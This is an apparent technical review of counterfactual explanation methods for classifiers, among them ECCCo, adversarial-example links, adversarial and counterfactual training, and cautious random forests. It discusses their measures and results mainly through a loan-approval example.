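Each $C_y$ is a number between 0 and 1 that replaces a yes-or-no value for whether class $y$ belongs in the prediction set, because the search needs a quantity that changes smoothly. With $\kappa=1$, the penalty is almost 0 for a point whose set contains only "approve" and about 1 for a point whose set contains both "approve" and "refuse".

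The procedure has four steps:

1. Start at the factual.
2. Compute the conformal threshold from examples kept out of training.
3. Move the point in small steps that reduce the objective.
4. Stop when the gradient is close to zero or the search reaches a maximum number of steps.

Altmeyer and colleagues continue the search after the target class becomes the more likely one, because stopping there would leave the counterfactual near the decision boundary. A variant, ECCCo+, searches only along the few directions in which the data vary most.

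Measuring unfaithfulness requires examples of what the classifier associates with the target class. Altmeyer and colleagues generate them by starting at a random point and repeating the step

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j\mid y^+)+\epsilon_j r_j,$$

which moves towards lower energy and adds random noise $r_j$. They take 500 steps for each example and, on the real-world datasets, generate ten examples for every counterfactual. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these examples. Implausibility is the same average, taken over real training examples of the target class.

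Some plausibility measures use the average distance to the target class so that a single outlier cannot decide the result, but a point in a gap can then score better than a real member of the class. Suppose the class consists of three equally large, tight clusters at the corners of a triangle with sides of 10. A real member of one cluster has an average distance of about 6.7 to the class. The empty centre of the triangle has an average distance of about 5.8, so it counts as more plausible.

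### What the experiments found

Altmeyer and colleagues compared ordinary networks with joint energy models, which learn both to classify and to generate realistic examples of each class. They used eight datasets, with 50 runs for artificial and tabular data and ten for images, and drew 100 factuals (the inputs to be explained) for each run. The table gives unfaithfulness first and implausibility second, and lower is better for both. The tabular results come from ensembles of five networks, and LeNet-5 is a network designed for images.

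| Data and classifier | Plain search | Schut | REVISE | ECCCo | ECCCo+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, ordinary | 4.04 / 1.13 | 4.00 / 1.15 | 3.96 / 0.58 | 3.69 / 1.94 | 3.88 / 1.20 |
| California housing, joint energy | 1.71 / 0.99 | 1.59 / 1.10 | 1.39 / 0.59 | 1.40 / 0.69 | 1.28 / 0.60 |
| Give Me Some Credit, ordinary | 4.10 / 0.95 | 4.04 / 1.21 | 4.09 / 0.63 | 3.84 / 2.13 | 3.79 / 1.81 |
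| Digits, simple network | 0.247 / 0.344 | 0.247 / 0.303 | 0.248 / 0.301 | 0.243 / 0.420 | 0.246 / 0.306 |
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 0.249 / 0.335 | 0.250 / 0.289 | 0.248 / 0.301 | 0.248 / 0.387 | 0.248 / 0.310 |

With joint energy models on the housing data, ECCCo lowered both unfaithfulness and implausibility compared with the plain search. With ordinary networks, it lowered unfaithfulness by 9% on the housing data but raised implausibility by 72%, and it more than doubled implausibility on the credit data. Altmeyer and colleagues write that ECCCo substantially improves plausibility on both tabular datasets, but their own figures for ordinary networks show the opposite.

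ECCCo's counterfactuals were also less plausible than the plain search's on both digit networks, although the differences in faithfulness were tiny. This happened even though LeNet-5 classified 98% of test digits correctly. On an artificial dataset whose classes a straight line can separate, an ordinary network was right 99% of the time, yet ECCCo raised implausibility from 0.07 to 0.31 while cutting unfaithfulness from 0.46 to 0.17.

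Altmeyer and colleagues see such results as a strength, since a counterfactual should look implausible when the model has learned something implausible. The housing results best support their case. The ordinary networks and the joint energy models had nearly the same accuracy, 88% and 86%. REVISE's counterfactuals also scored nearly the same for both, 0.58 and 0.59, so an auditor who saw only those would find no difference between the models. ECCCo's counterfactuals scored 1.94 for the ordinary networks and 0.69 for the joint energy models.

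With the joint energy models, however, REVISE matched ECCCo on faithfulness (1.39 against 1.40) and was more plausible, so the second model did not measurably reduce faithfulness where the classifier had learned the data well.

The experiments also show that, on the ordinary housing networks, nearly all of ECCCo's improvement in faithfulness over the plain search comes from its energy penalty. Removing that penalty raised unfaithfulness from 3.69 to 4.03, almost the same as the plain search. Altmeyer and colleagues say that reducing uncertainty also plays an important role in faithfulness, but removing the conformal penalty raised unfaithfulness only to 3.70.

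The image scores are harder to interpret. On the simple digit network, Schut's method and REVISE had almost the same average implausibility, although Schut's image looked adversarial and REVISE's looked something like a seven. Judging the images by eye, Altmeyer and colleagues thought ECCCo+ did much better than REVISE, even though REVISE scored slightly better. They add that REVISE had to use the same optimiser as the other methods and did better with larger steps.

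ECCCo leads in faithfulness partly because its search minimises the same energy that generates the examples used to judge it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns explanations of language models, argues that a check on an explanation must be independent enough to refute it. An independent check on ECCCo would need evidence of what the network has learned that does not come from the network's energy.

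### Whether "faithful" covers a small pocket

The plain search had the highest unfaithfulness in all three tabular rows, although it comes closest to simply finding a small change that flips the decision. (It ran until the gradient nearly vanished, so even its results lie somewhat beyond the nearest counterfactual.) Energy-based faithfulness is therefore a poor defence of the nearest counterfactual, and the defence is weakest when that counterfactual lies in a small pocket.

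Suppose a network's score for approval is 10 throughout the region where real borrowers repaid and 2 in a pocket a thousandth of the size. The density $p_\theta$ is lower in the pocket by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000, so about one in three million examples drawn from $p_\theta$ would fall there. A counterfactual in the pocket would be far from nearly all the generated examples and would count as unfaithful, even though the network approves everyone there.

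How Altmeyer and colleagues generate examples makes little difference to this. They add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, although the formula requires about 1.4 for their step size. Their examples therefore move almost straight down to a nearby low point of the energy and stay there. An example that started near a pocket might end in it, but with only ten examples this would rarely happen for a small pocket, and the other nine would still dominate the average.

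Energy also depends on the overall level of a network's scores, which has no effect on its decisions. If a network scores an applicant 3 for approval and 1 for refusal, its confidence in approval is 88%. If the scores are 13 and 11, the confidence is still 88%, but the energy falls from about −3 to about −13. Ordinary training rewards only the right confidences, so it does not fix the overall level of the scores. Two networks could therefore give every possible applicant the same decision with the same confidence and still have different "faithful" counterfactuals.

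Training a joint energy model constrains the energy level, because it lowers the energy of real examples and raises that of generated ones. This may be one reason ECCCo did so much better on these models. It also means an implausible result from ECCCo on an ordinary network is weaker evidence of a bad classifier than it seems.

Large empty regions can count as faithful for another reason. Hein and colleagues showed that the scores of a ReLU network change linearly far from the data. Where the score for the target class rises without limit, the energy falls without limit, so $Z$ is infinite unless something bounds the features or the energy. A search for low energy would then keep moving outwards. Altmeyer and colleagues report that the energy term sometimes makes ECCCo overshoot unless they regularise that term, and they suggest no dataset-specific cause.

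The measure cannot be used on random forests because they have no gradient to follow. Altmeyer and colleagues did not apply ECCCo to decision trees, but they suggest that a search without gradients could still use its penalties.

Other researchers use "faithful" more broadly, for an explanation that accurately reflects how the model reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats this as a matter of degree and proposes crediting an explanation for each correct prediction it supports about how the model would behave if something changed. Reporting the pocket in the three-tree forest earns credit under this test because it lets the reader predict that the forest will approve high earners with hardly any savings. Someone who knew only the advice to save more would probably predict a refusal. But if the test cases came from real applicants, few or none would fall in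 the pocket, so reporting it would earn almost nothing.

### Whether fooling a model explains it

If a few faint changes to an image of a nine make the network classify it as a seven, the changed image is a valid counterfactual, but it looks like a trick. People who defend the nearest counterfactual therefore need to say when such an image also counts as an explanation.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, ask why the same calculation gives a helpful answer about a loan but a baffling one about an image. Wachter and colleagues had argued that research on adversarial examples used unsuitable distances, which spread small changes over many pixels, and that altered images do not come from a possible world. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. In most cases, changing a single visible pixel can make an image classifier choose a wrong class, and the change still explains nothing.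 Adversarial images have also fooled classifiers after being printed and photographed with cheap cameras, so it is hard to call them impossible.

According to Browne and Swift, the difference is what the features mean to the person reading the explanation. People can reason about income and age, but the redness of one pixel is not a reason to call something a building. An explanation can also be clear when the reason it gives is a bad one. If changing an applicant's race would have changed a hiring decision, that is grounds for rejecting the decision.

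For images, some supporters of this view would like counterfactuals about concepts inside the network. In an invented example, a photograph would have been classified as a car instead of a building if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. But most units don't seem to have such a clear meaning. Researchers have found a single unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2025) supports part of their argument. It describes a realistic image that is close to the original photograph of a jay but that a classifier labels as a bulbul, another kind of bird. Because the changes could fall anywhere in the image, it is nearly impossible to tell which mattered. A counterfactual can therefore be plausible without being understandable.

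However, changing a meaningful feature can still trick a classifier. Freiesleben's applicant who invents two pets changes an easily understood feature and still fools the lender. Freiesleben also points to methods, including FACE, that seem to give meaningful counterfactuals for images without using higher-level concepts. By his own criterion, an input is an adversarial example only if the classifier misclassifies it. He adds that a counterfactual must be the nearest input with a different class, whereas an adversarial example only has to lie within a chosen distance.

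He argues for this with an imaginary classifier that gives the correct class to every input that has one. One could still search for its counterfactuals, such as a nine that resembles a given three, but it would have no adversarial examples because nobody could fool it. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore cannot be the same thing.

Freiesleben's criterion, unlike fidelity, distinguishes the two images. People would still call the plain search's image a nine, so the network has misclassified it and it is adversarial. If REVISE's image really is a seven, the network has classified it correctly. But Freiesleben does not treat misclassification as a defect in an explanation, so his criterion does not require an explainer to withhold the adversarial image. He values misclassified counterfactuals for contesting decisions and finding bugs.

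The criterion runs into trouble in gaps, because not every input has a true label. Freiesleben distinguishes three kinds of unfamiliar input, using a lender that records salary and number of pets:

| Kind of input | His example | Can the classifier be wrong about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless | A negative number of pets | No, since there is no correct class |
| Unrealistic | Five million pets | Probably not |
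| Realistic but unseen | A salary of €29,000 and four pets | Yes, but nobody has recorded the correct class |

The last column applies his rule that only inputs with a true label can be adversarial, so the most absurd artifacts are not adversarial. Even his perfect classifier could have them, because it only has to be right about inputs that have a correct class. It could approve applicants with −1 pets and refuse everyone around them. A search for the nearest counterfactual could then return an applicant with −1 pets.

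The pocket in the three-tree forest is of the third kind, since some people earn a lot and save little. Whether the forest misclassifies them depends on what the label means. Browne and Swift argue that decisions about loans, jobs and bail have no ground truth apart from the decision itself, which would mean that no approval could be a misclassification and that even the applicant with the invented pets would not have an adversarial example. Their argument goes too far for lending, because borrowers repay or default whatever the lender predicted. But a lender never finds out whether the people it refuses would have repaid, and in a gap it has few or no past borrowers to learn from. Freiesleben's criterion therefore has an answer in principle, but an explainer has no way to find out what it is.

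Freiesleben suggests a way to identify adversarial changes without observing the true outcome. If we know what causes the outcome, we can call a change adversarial when it alters causally irrelevant features and unjustly changes the prediction. For example, owning more pets does not make people repay their loans, so nobody needs to lend to the applicant and wait to see what happens. The same reasoning could apply to a counterfactual that rests on a gap in the training data, such as one in which the applicant gives up savings, because that is also unlikely to make someone a better borrower. But Freiesleben acknowledges that causal models are extremely hard to obtain and may be unsuitable for pixels.

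Browne and Swift's account gives a clearer answer for the pocket, though it does not identify the pocket as an artifact. Because both features are meaningful, a developer who reads "approved if savings fall below £10,000" can see at once that something is wrong. An artifact among pixels would be equally real but much harder to learn from.

### Useful to whom?

A counterfactual can be true of the model and still be useless to the applicant. Freiesleben distinguishes explanations at the level of the model, which describe input changes that alter the prediction, from explanations at the level of the real world, which describe changes that alter the actual outcome. The pocket counterfactual is true at the level of the model. If the applicant at (7, 2) gives up £10,000 of savings, the forest will approve her, but she will be no more able to repay and could end up with less money and a debt she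 cannot afford.

A refused loan applicant might want to contest the decision instead of following advice on how to get approved. A counterfactual showing that the system would approve her if she had less money would then be much more useful to her than sensible advice about saving, because a lender would struggle to defend such a system. Which kind of counterfactual she needs depends on what she means to do with it.

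The two views conflict less than they seem to, because both counterfactuals are true statements about the classifier. The nearest one is the smallest change that would have been enough, but only the one in a region well covered by training data comes with evidence that similar people repaid. A lender could give both and explain this difference. It would mislead the applicant if it called the supported one the smallest change or presented the nearest one as advice.

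The conflict arises when the applicant receives a single counterfactual with no such label. Most people would probably read it as advice, and bad advice can cost them money, so a counterfactual supported by the training data is the safer default for applicants. An auditor loses little from this choice. The nearest counterfactual for one case shows at most one artifact and does not show how large it is, and the auditor cannot recognise it as an artifact without the training data. With that data and access to the model, the auditor could search for pockets directly, as Laugel and colleagues do. A developer who finds a pocket can also change the model, which the applicant and the auditor cannot do.

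## The view that the model should be repaired

If a lender discovers that its forest approves high earners with almost no savings, it can retrain the forest until it no longer does. An ordinary search for the nearest counterfactual will then stop returning that artifact, without any change to the explainer. On this view, a misleading counterfactual is a symptom of a fragile model and should be fixed in training. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues argue that models, rather than explanation methods, should be accountable for plausible explanations that people can act on.

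Much of the case for repair comes from research on adversarial examples. If attacks and counterfactual searches find the same points, training that defends a model against attacks should also improve its counterfactuals.

### Why a counterfactual search is also an attack

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two coincide. Suppose a classifier approves applicants with a positive score $f$, and that near the applicant $x$ this score is linear with weights $w$. A change $\delta$ then moves the score to $f(x)+w\cdot\delta$, and it reaches the boundary when $w\cdot\delta=-f(x)$. Since $\lvert w\cdot\delta\rvert$ is at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$, the change must have a length of at least $\lvert f(x)\rvert/\lVert w\rVert$. Only a change along $w$ is that short, so the smallest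 one is

$$\delta=-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

With $w=(3,4)$ and $f(x)=-5$, the squared length of $w$ is 25 and the change is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. This change adds $3\times0.6+4\times0.8=5$ to the applicant's score, bringing it to 0.

DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, takes the same step. If the score is not linear, DeepFool recomputes the weights at the new point and steps again until the class changes.

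The search by Wachter and colleagues comes close to the same answer. With a squared Euclidean distance, a target score of 0 and a weight $\lambda$ on the distance, it minimises

$$\bigl(f(x)+w\cdot\delta\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\delta=-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2+\lambda}\,w,$$

which differs from the DeepFool step only by the $\lambda$ in the denominator. Any positive $\lambda$ makes the search stop short of the boundary. In the example, the score ends at about −0.19 when $\lambda$ is 1 and at −0.002 when $\lambda$ is 0.01. The two methods therefore agree only in the limit as $\lambda$ tends to zero. (At exactly zero, distance no longer counts, and every point on the boundary is equally good.)

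Pawelczyk and colleagues give a different condition for equality, $\lambda^*=\lVert w\rVert^2/(\lVert w\rVert^2-1)$, but it contradicts their formula for the counterfactual. In the example, $\lambda^*$ is 25/24, and substituting it gives a score of −0.2, which is still a refusal. The mistake arises because they drop a factor of $1/\lambda$ when they invert a matrix in their proof. Their conclusion still holds after the correction, because developers can make $\lambda$ as small as they like.

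They also compare the search with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which minimises the squared distance plus $c$ times a penalty that applies only while the classifier still refuses. For a linear score the penalty is $-2f$, and the best change is $c\,w$ until it reaches the boundary. In the example, $c=0.2$ again gives $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Pawelczyk and colleagues treat this as a special setting, but every larger $c$ gives the same point, because the penalty is zero from the boundary onwards and a longer change would only add distance.

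Freiesleben requires an adversarial example to be misclassified, and none of this proves that the shared point is. The algebra locates the point but does not establish whether the applicant there would repay.

### Attacks on the data manifold

Counterfactual explanations remain linked to adversarial attacks even when the search is restricted to the data manifold. The natural adversarial example, an attack by Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018), searches the codes of a generative model for the smallest change that decodes to an input the classifier assigns to another class, much as C-CHVAE does. If the two methods use the same encoder and decoder, and the explainer may change every feature, their objectives are identical. An adversarial example can therefore lie outside the gaps in the training data, at least as far as a generative model can locate them.

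Pawelczyk and colleagues checked the resemblance on real datasets, including Adult, which records whether people earn more than $50,000, and COMPAS, which concerns release on bail. For each person, they ranked the features by how much the counterfactual changed them, ranked them again by how much the attack changed them, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

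| Data and classifier | Plain search and Carlini–Wagner | Plain search and DeepFool | Plain search and natural attack | C-CHVAE and natural attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

With neural networks, the two methods confined to the manifold resembled each other most. With logistic regression on Adult, both gradient attacks were closer to the plain search than those two methods were to each other. The near-perfect correlations are less surprising than they look, because the two methods were running almost the same search. Zhao and colleagues' attack normally uses a different kind of generative model, but Pawelczyk and colleagues gave it C-CHVAE's autoencoder to make the comparison consistent. A rank correlation also ignores the size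 of the changes, so one method could move every feature twice as far as the other and the correlation would still be 1.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models. They also suggest that research on defending models could improve explanations.

### What adversarial training protects

The standard defence is adversarial training. Instead of fitting each training example $x_i$ alone, the developers fit the worst point in a small region around it:

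$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(y_i,\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\bigr).$$

The inner maximum is an attack that may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. The training program approximates it by taking several small steps in the direction that increases the loss, moving the point back into the region whenever it leaves. The program then trains the classifier to give the attacked point the original class.

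Adversarial training can remove some odd advice. In the earlier example, the lender had defaulters up to (5, 5), repayers from (7, 7) and three rules that fit its records. The rule that led to odd advice approves when three times income minus twice savings exceeds 6. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the attack can move the defaulter at (5, 5) to (5.5, 4.5), where this rule gives 7.5 and approves. Adversarial training would therefore rule it out. The other two rules, income plus savings above 12 and income above 6, both withstand any attack smaller than 1.

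But adversarial training gives no way to choose between those two rules. They give different classes to an applicant with an income of 8 and savings of 3, who lies far outside the protected region around every past applicant. Making $\varepsilon$ large enough to include her would require the classifier to give the same class to borrowers whose real outcomes differ.

The protected regions also cover very little of the space when there are many features. If every feature runs from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, each example protects a box with sides of 0.2. With ten features, a million such boxes cover at most about 10% of the space, and with fifteen features, at most about 0.003%. Training may still smooth the classifier outside the boxes, but the objective doesn't require it. A model can therefore pass every robustness test on real cases and still contain a pocket more than $\varepsilon$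 from every example.

Model robustness and freedom from artifacts therefore overlap but are not the same. A pocket that reaches within $\varepsilon$ of a training example of another class violates both. If an attack succeeds among densely packed examples, the model is not robust, but no gap is involved. A pocket in a wide gap is an artifact even though no small attack on a real example can reach it.

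In his bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) tested how far making networks robust to attacks also improves their explanations. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and on California housing data, either normally or against attacks of three strengths. He then generated counterfactuals using ECCCo without its conformal penalty. One set of searches stopped as soon as the target class had a probability above one half, while the other continued until the gradient almost vanished or the search had taken 1,000 steps, to find what the network associates most strongly with the class. He measured implausibility as a counterfactual's average distance to the 100 nearest examples of the target class, using a measure of visual similarity for the digits.

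| Data and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under a multi-step attack | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility deep in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| Digits, weak attack | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| Digits, strong attack | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, ordinary | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Housing, weak attack | 84.0% | 35.0% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
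| Housing, strong attack | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.20 | 2.76 |

For digits, the robust networks gave more plausible counterfactuals both at the boundary and deep in the class, and training against stronger attacks helped more deep in the class. On the housing data, strong adversarial training made counterfactuals 29% less implausible at the boundary but 17% more implausible deep in the class. Senthilkumar suggests that training moved the region where the network scores each class highest away from the data. This is possible because the training objective rewards correct classification near the examples but doesn't constrain where the scores peak.

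The housing networks also lost almost nine points of accuracy. Senthilkumar points out that a small change leaves a picture of a digit looking the same but can turn a row of a table into a materially different case. Adversarial training then trains the network to keep the old class for a case that may belong in a new one. The thesis tested only one small architecture on each dataset, so its evidence is modest, but it gives little reason to expect results on images to carry over to loans.

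### Training away from the data, and averaging models

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) tried to make classifiers robust on inputs unlike the training data as well as on inputs like it. According to Senthilkumar, they inspected images and found that counterfactuals for robust classifiers showed the features of the target class more clearly than counterfactuals for ordinary classifiers did.

One way to train away from the data is to extend the noise images that Hein and colleagues used. Developers choose points $u_j$ where there are no examples, search around each for the place where the classifier is most confident, and penalise that confidence:

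$$\sum_j\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \max_k\ \log p_k(u_j+\delta).$$

Here $p_k$ is the confidence in class $k$. A confident pocket around one of these points becomes uncertain, and a search that requires high confidence in approval will skip it. A search that only needs approval to be slightly more likely than refusal could still end there. The developers also have to decide where to put the points. A million of them would protect no more space than a million real examples do, so most of a large gap would be unaffected unless the classifier generalised from them.

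Another remedy is to average several networks. Suppose developers train five networks on the same examples, each from different random starting weights. All five have to fit those examples, but they may predict different classes in a gap. If one gives approval a confidence of 0.9 at a point in the gap and the other four give 0.1, the average is 0.26 and the ensemble predicts refusal. Altmeyer and colleagues similarly explain that averaging reduces the reliance on any single fit when many fits are consistent with the data. They cite Schut and colleagues (2021), who found plausible counterfactuals almost trivial to generate for ensembles of networks that had also undergone adversarial training.

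That finding covers the two remedies together, so it does not isolate the effect of averaging. Averaging alone was not enough in the ECCCo housing experiments, where ensembles of ordinary networks gave implausible counterfactuals. It also fails where all the networks make the same mistake, as they might if they share an architecture and extend the same trend into the gap. Combining models can also create pockets, as it does in random forests.

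### Counterfactual training

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues use the explainer to find the model's faults during training. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw some training examples and give each a random target class other than its predicted one.
2. Search for a counterfactual for each, using the model as it currently stands.
3. Keep the finished counterfactual $x'$ and pair it with a real example $x^+$ of the target class. Also keep the furthest intermediate point $x_{\text{adv}}$ at which no feature had yet changed by more than $\varepsilon$.
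4. Update the model's weights with all of these points.

The update lowers the sum

$$\begin{aligned}
&L\bigl(f_\theta(x),y\bigr)+\lambda_{\text{div}}\bigl[E_\theta(x^+\mid y^+)-E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)\bigr]\\
&\quad+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,L\bigl(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),y\bigr)+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\bigl[E_\theta(x^+\mid y^+)^2+E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)^2\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on training examples. The energy $E_\theta$ is minus the score for the target class, as in ECCCo, so the second term is the counterfactual's score minus the real example's. If a real borrower scores 4 for approval and the counterfactual scores 5, this term is $-4+5=1$. Training reduces it by raising the borrower's score and lowering the counterfactual's. As counterfactuals come to resemble real borrowers, the two effects gradually cancel.

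The third term provides adversarial training with almost no extra computation. Early in the search for a counterfactual, the input has barely changed and should keep its original class, so this term penalizes the model for misclassifying it. The last term keeps the energies small. Without it, the model could reduce the second term indefinitely by driving one score up and the other down.

This method has an advantage over protecting a box around each example because it trains on the points where searches end, including points in gaps. But a gap that the training searches never enter does not affect the weights, and another explainer might still find it.

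Altmeyer and colleagues also tried to make classifiers rely less on features that people cannot change. When age is one of these features, they copy the counterfactual's age into the real example before comparing the two. Training on the comparison can then increase the model's weight on other features, but does not push it to put more weight on age. They prove that this reduces a linear classifier's relative weight on age under strong assumptions about the data, including that features are independent within each class. In the experiments, the method removed all measured sensitivity to age on one credit dataset, but sensitivity rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on another. They warn that other features may act as proxies for age, so protecting age alone is not enough.

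### What counterfactual training achieved

Altmeyer and colleagues used nine datasets: four artificial ones with two features, four real tabular ones and one of handwritten digits. They compared each network with a conventionally trained network of the same design, which they call a weak baseline. They used ECCCo without its conformal penalty to generate explanations, both during training and in the main tests.

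They measured implausibility by average distance, as in the ECCCo experiments, and by a second measure that compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole target class. The second measure is zero only if the two distributions match. The table shows the difference between ordinary and counterfactual training on the real data, with no restrictions on which features could change. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 1% level. Validity is the share of searches that reached the target class.

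| Dataset | Implausibility, average distance | Implausibility, distributions | Distance from the factual | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.2% | −34%* | +5% | 0.99 → 0.68 |
| California housing | −11%* | −63%* | +33%* | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Credit-card default | −10%* | −50%* | −27%* | 1.00 → 0.72 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11%* | −25%* | +22%* | 1.00 → 0.94 |
| Digits | −6%* | +70% | +41%* | 1.00 → 1.00 |

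Implausibility, measured by average distance, fell by about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets and did not change significantly on the fourth, Adult. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the searches produced too few valid counterfactuals during training on Adult because it has many categorical features. The reduction of "up to 90%" in their introduction comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles and was measured by comparing distributions. Neither measure improved on overlapping artificial clusters.

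Counterfactual training also made the networks much more robust. When Altmeyer and colleagues attacked the test cases with changes of up to 0.1 per feature, the accuracy of ordinary networks fell almost to zero in some cases, while that of the counterfactually trained ones fell much less. Counterfactual training barely changed accuracy on unaltered cases, except on Give Me Some Credit, where accuracy dropped substantially. They think meaningless associations had inflated the ordinary network's accuracy there. But those associations helped it predict test cases it had never seen, so they must have carried some information about who defaults, even if they were fragile.

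They also trained networks without the energy comparison or without the adversarial term. Each term improved plausibility and robustness by itself. The energy comparison affected plausibility more overall, though they had weighted it twice as heavily. Adding the adversarial term helped on Adult and the digits. On the two credit datasets, the full method was the most robust, but its explanations were no more plausible than those produced with either term alone. A developer could therefore get some of the benefit from ordinary adversarial training or a joint energy model.

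The results also depended on the explainer used during training. ECCCo worked best, while REVISE often gave smaller improvements or made counterfactuals less plausible. REVISE's autoencoder tends to correct a counterfactual before the classifier can learn from it, so the training misses the faults it should repair. This supports the concern that realistic explanations can hide a bad model. However, ECCCo also produced the counterfactuals for the main tests, so those results do not show that counterfactuals from a plain search for the nearest point would improve as much.

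Developers can use the method without retraining a model from scratch. On the artificial datasets, normal training for the first half of the time followed by counterfactual training for the second half still produced the improvements.

### Whether lost validity is a loss

After counterfactual training, 32% of the searches on Adult and 28% of those on the credit-card data failed to reach the target class. Altmeyer and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, because training removes implausible counterfactuals that require only small changes, so fewer valid ones remain and they are harder to find. They add that longer searches would reach the target class more often, that applicants care about the size of a change and not the number of search steps, and that even a valid counterfactual may require too large a change to be useful.

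The point about longer searches is sound. If a classifier places any real example in the target class, that example is a valid counterfactual for everyone whose features are free to change. A validity of 0.68 therefore means that the explainer stopped searching too soon in 32% of cases. But this weakens the case for repairing the model and leaving the explainer alone, because an applicant whose search fails gets no explanation unless somebody also changes the search.

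Their claim about the size of the changes is weaker. They write that distances fell for most datasets, but their figures show a fall on only four of the nine. Three of those four are artificial, and the fourth is the credit-card data, where more than a quarter of searches failed. Distances rose significantly on four others, including three of the five real datasets.

Failed searches also affect the plausibility results, because Altmeyer and colleagues averaged over valid counterfactuals only. On the credit-card data, average implausibility fell from 22.0 to 19.8 while validity fell from 1.00 to 0.72. If 72% of the counterfactuals under ordinary training already averaged 19.8 and the other 28% averaged 27.8, the overall average would be 22.0, and losing the worse group would produce the whole improvement without making any remaining counterfactual more plausible. Such losses cannot explain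 the housing results, where every search succeeded in both cases. They are also unlikely to explain the Give Me Some Credit results, because the lost 6% would have to be almost three times as implausible as the average.

If training had removed the worst counterfactuals, that would still be an improvement of the kind Altmeyer and colleagues describe. But a failed search could have lost a sensible counterfactual just as easily as an artifact. Running the searches for longer and checking where the missing cases end up would show which kind had been lost. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest longer searches as a remedy but do not report this check.

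Other researchers have tried to make the favourable class easier to reach. Altmeyer and colleagues describe a method by Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani that trains a classifier to be susceptible to attacks targeting that class, so that people can obtain the better decision with high probability. An applicant benefits if the nearby approval reflects something that would help her repay. If it doesn't, the training has created the kind of approval that other developers try to remove. What counts as repair therefore depends on whether the lender wants approvals to be easy to obtain or well supported by past borrowers.

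### Models that abstain

Under all the methods so far, the classifier still returns a single class at every point, and in a wide gap in the training data that class is still partly a guess. A cautious classifier may instead return both classes when the evidence is weak. Zhang, Quost and Masson (2026) study such a forest in *Counterfactual Explanations for Cautious Random Forests*.

Each leaf of an ordinary tree estimates the probability of approval from the training examples inside it. A leaf in a cautious forest gives an interval. If it holds $N$ examples, of which $n$ were approved, the interval is

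$$\left[\frac{n}{N+s},\ \frac{n+s}{N+s}\right].$$

The parameter $s$ acts as a count of imaginary examples whose classes are unknown. The lower end of the interval assumes they were all refusals, and the upper end assumes they were all approvals. With $s=2$, a leaf whose only example is an approval gives an interval from 1/3 to 1, while a leaf with ten approvals and no refusals gives 5/6 to 1.

A tree definitely votes for approval if its whole interval is at least 0.5, and possibly does if only the upper end exceeds 0.5. When the trees have equal weight, the forest approves if more than half of them definitely vote for approval, and refuses if fewer than half definitely or possibly do. Otherwise it returns both classes.

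This rule removes the pocket from the three-tree forest. Tree 3 approved there because of a single example, the man at (2, 0.5). His leaf's interval now runs from 1/3 to 1, so tree 3's vote is undecided. At least one of the three trees approves and at most two do, so the forest returns both classes. A search for a definite approval for the applicant at (7, 2) has to reach savings above 6, where trees 1 and 2 both approve.

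However, the repair is sensitive to the choice of $s$, which researchers often recommend setting to 1 or 2. With $s=1$, the man's leaf has an interval from 0.5 to 1, which counts as a definite approval, so the pocket returns. Zhang and colleagues used $s=2$ and grew every tree until each leaf contained only one class. In such a leaf with $n$ examples, the lower end of the interval for that class is $n/(n+2)$, which reaches 0.5 at two examples. Their trees were therefore undecided only in leaves with a single training example.

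The interval also measures the evidence in each tree's leaf, not the evidence near the applicant. Suppose ten low earners with savings below 1 had been approved instead of one. Tree 3 would definitely approve anyone with so little savings, and tree 1 would still definitely approve high earners. The forest would therefore confidently approve high earners with hardly any savings, although the data contained nobody like them. A cautious forest can thus miss the combinations that create pockets when many trees vote.

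Zhang and colleagues designed their method to explain undecided cases, not to eliminate pockets. For each undecided case, their program searches the forest's cells for the nearest point with a definite answer, skipping groups of cells that are further away than the best counterfactual found so far. To keep counterfactuals plausible, they use the Local Outlier Factor rather than relying on abstention. Before accepting a closer point, the program computes this factor with 20 neighbours and discards the point if it scores above 1.5.

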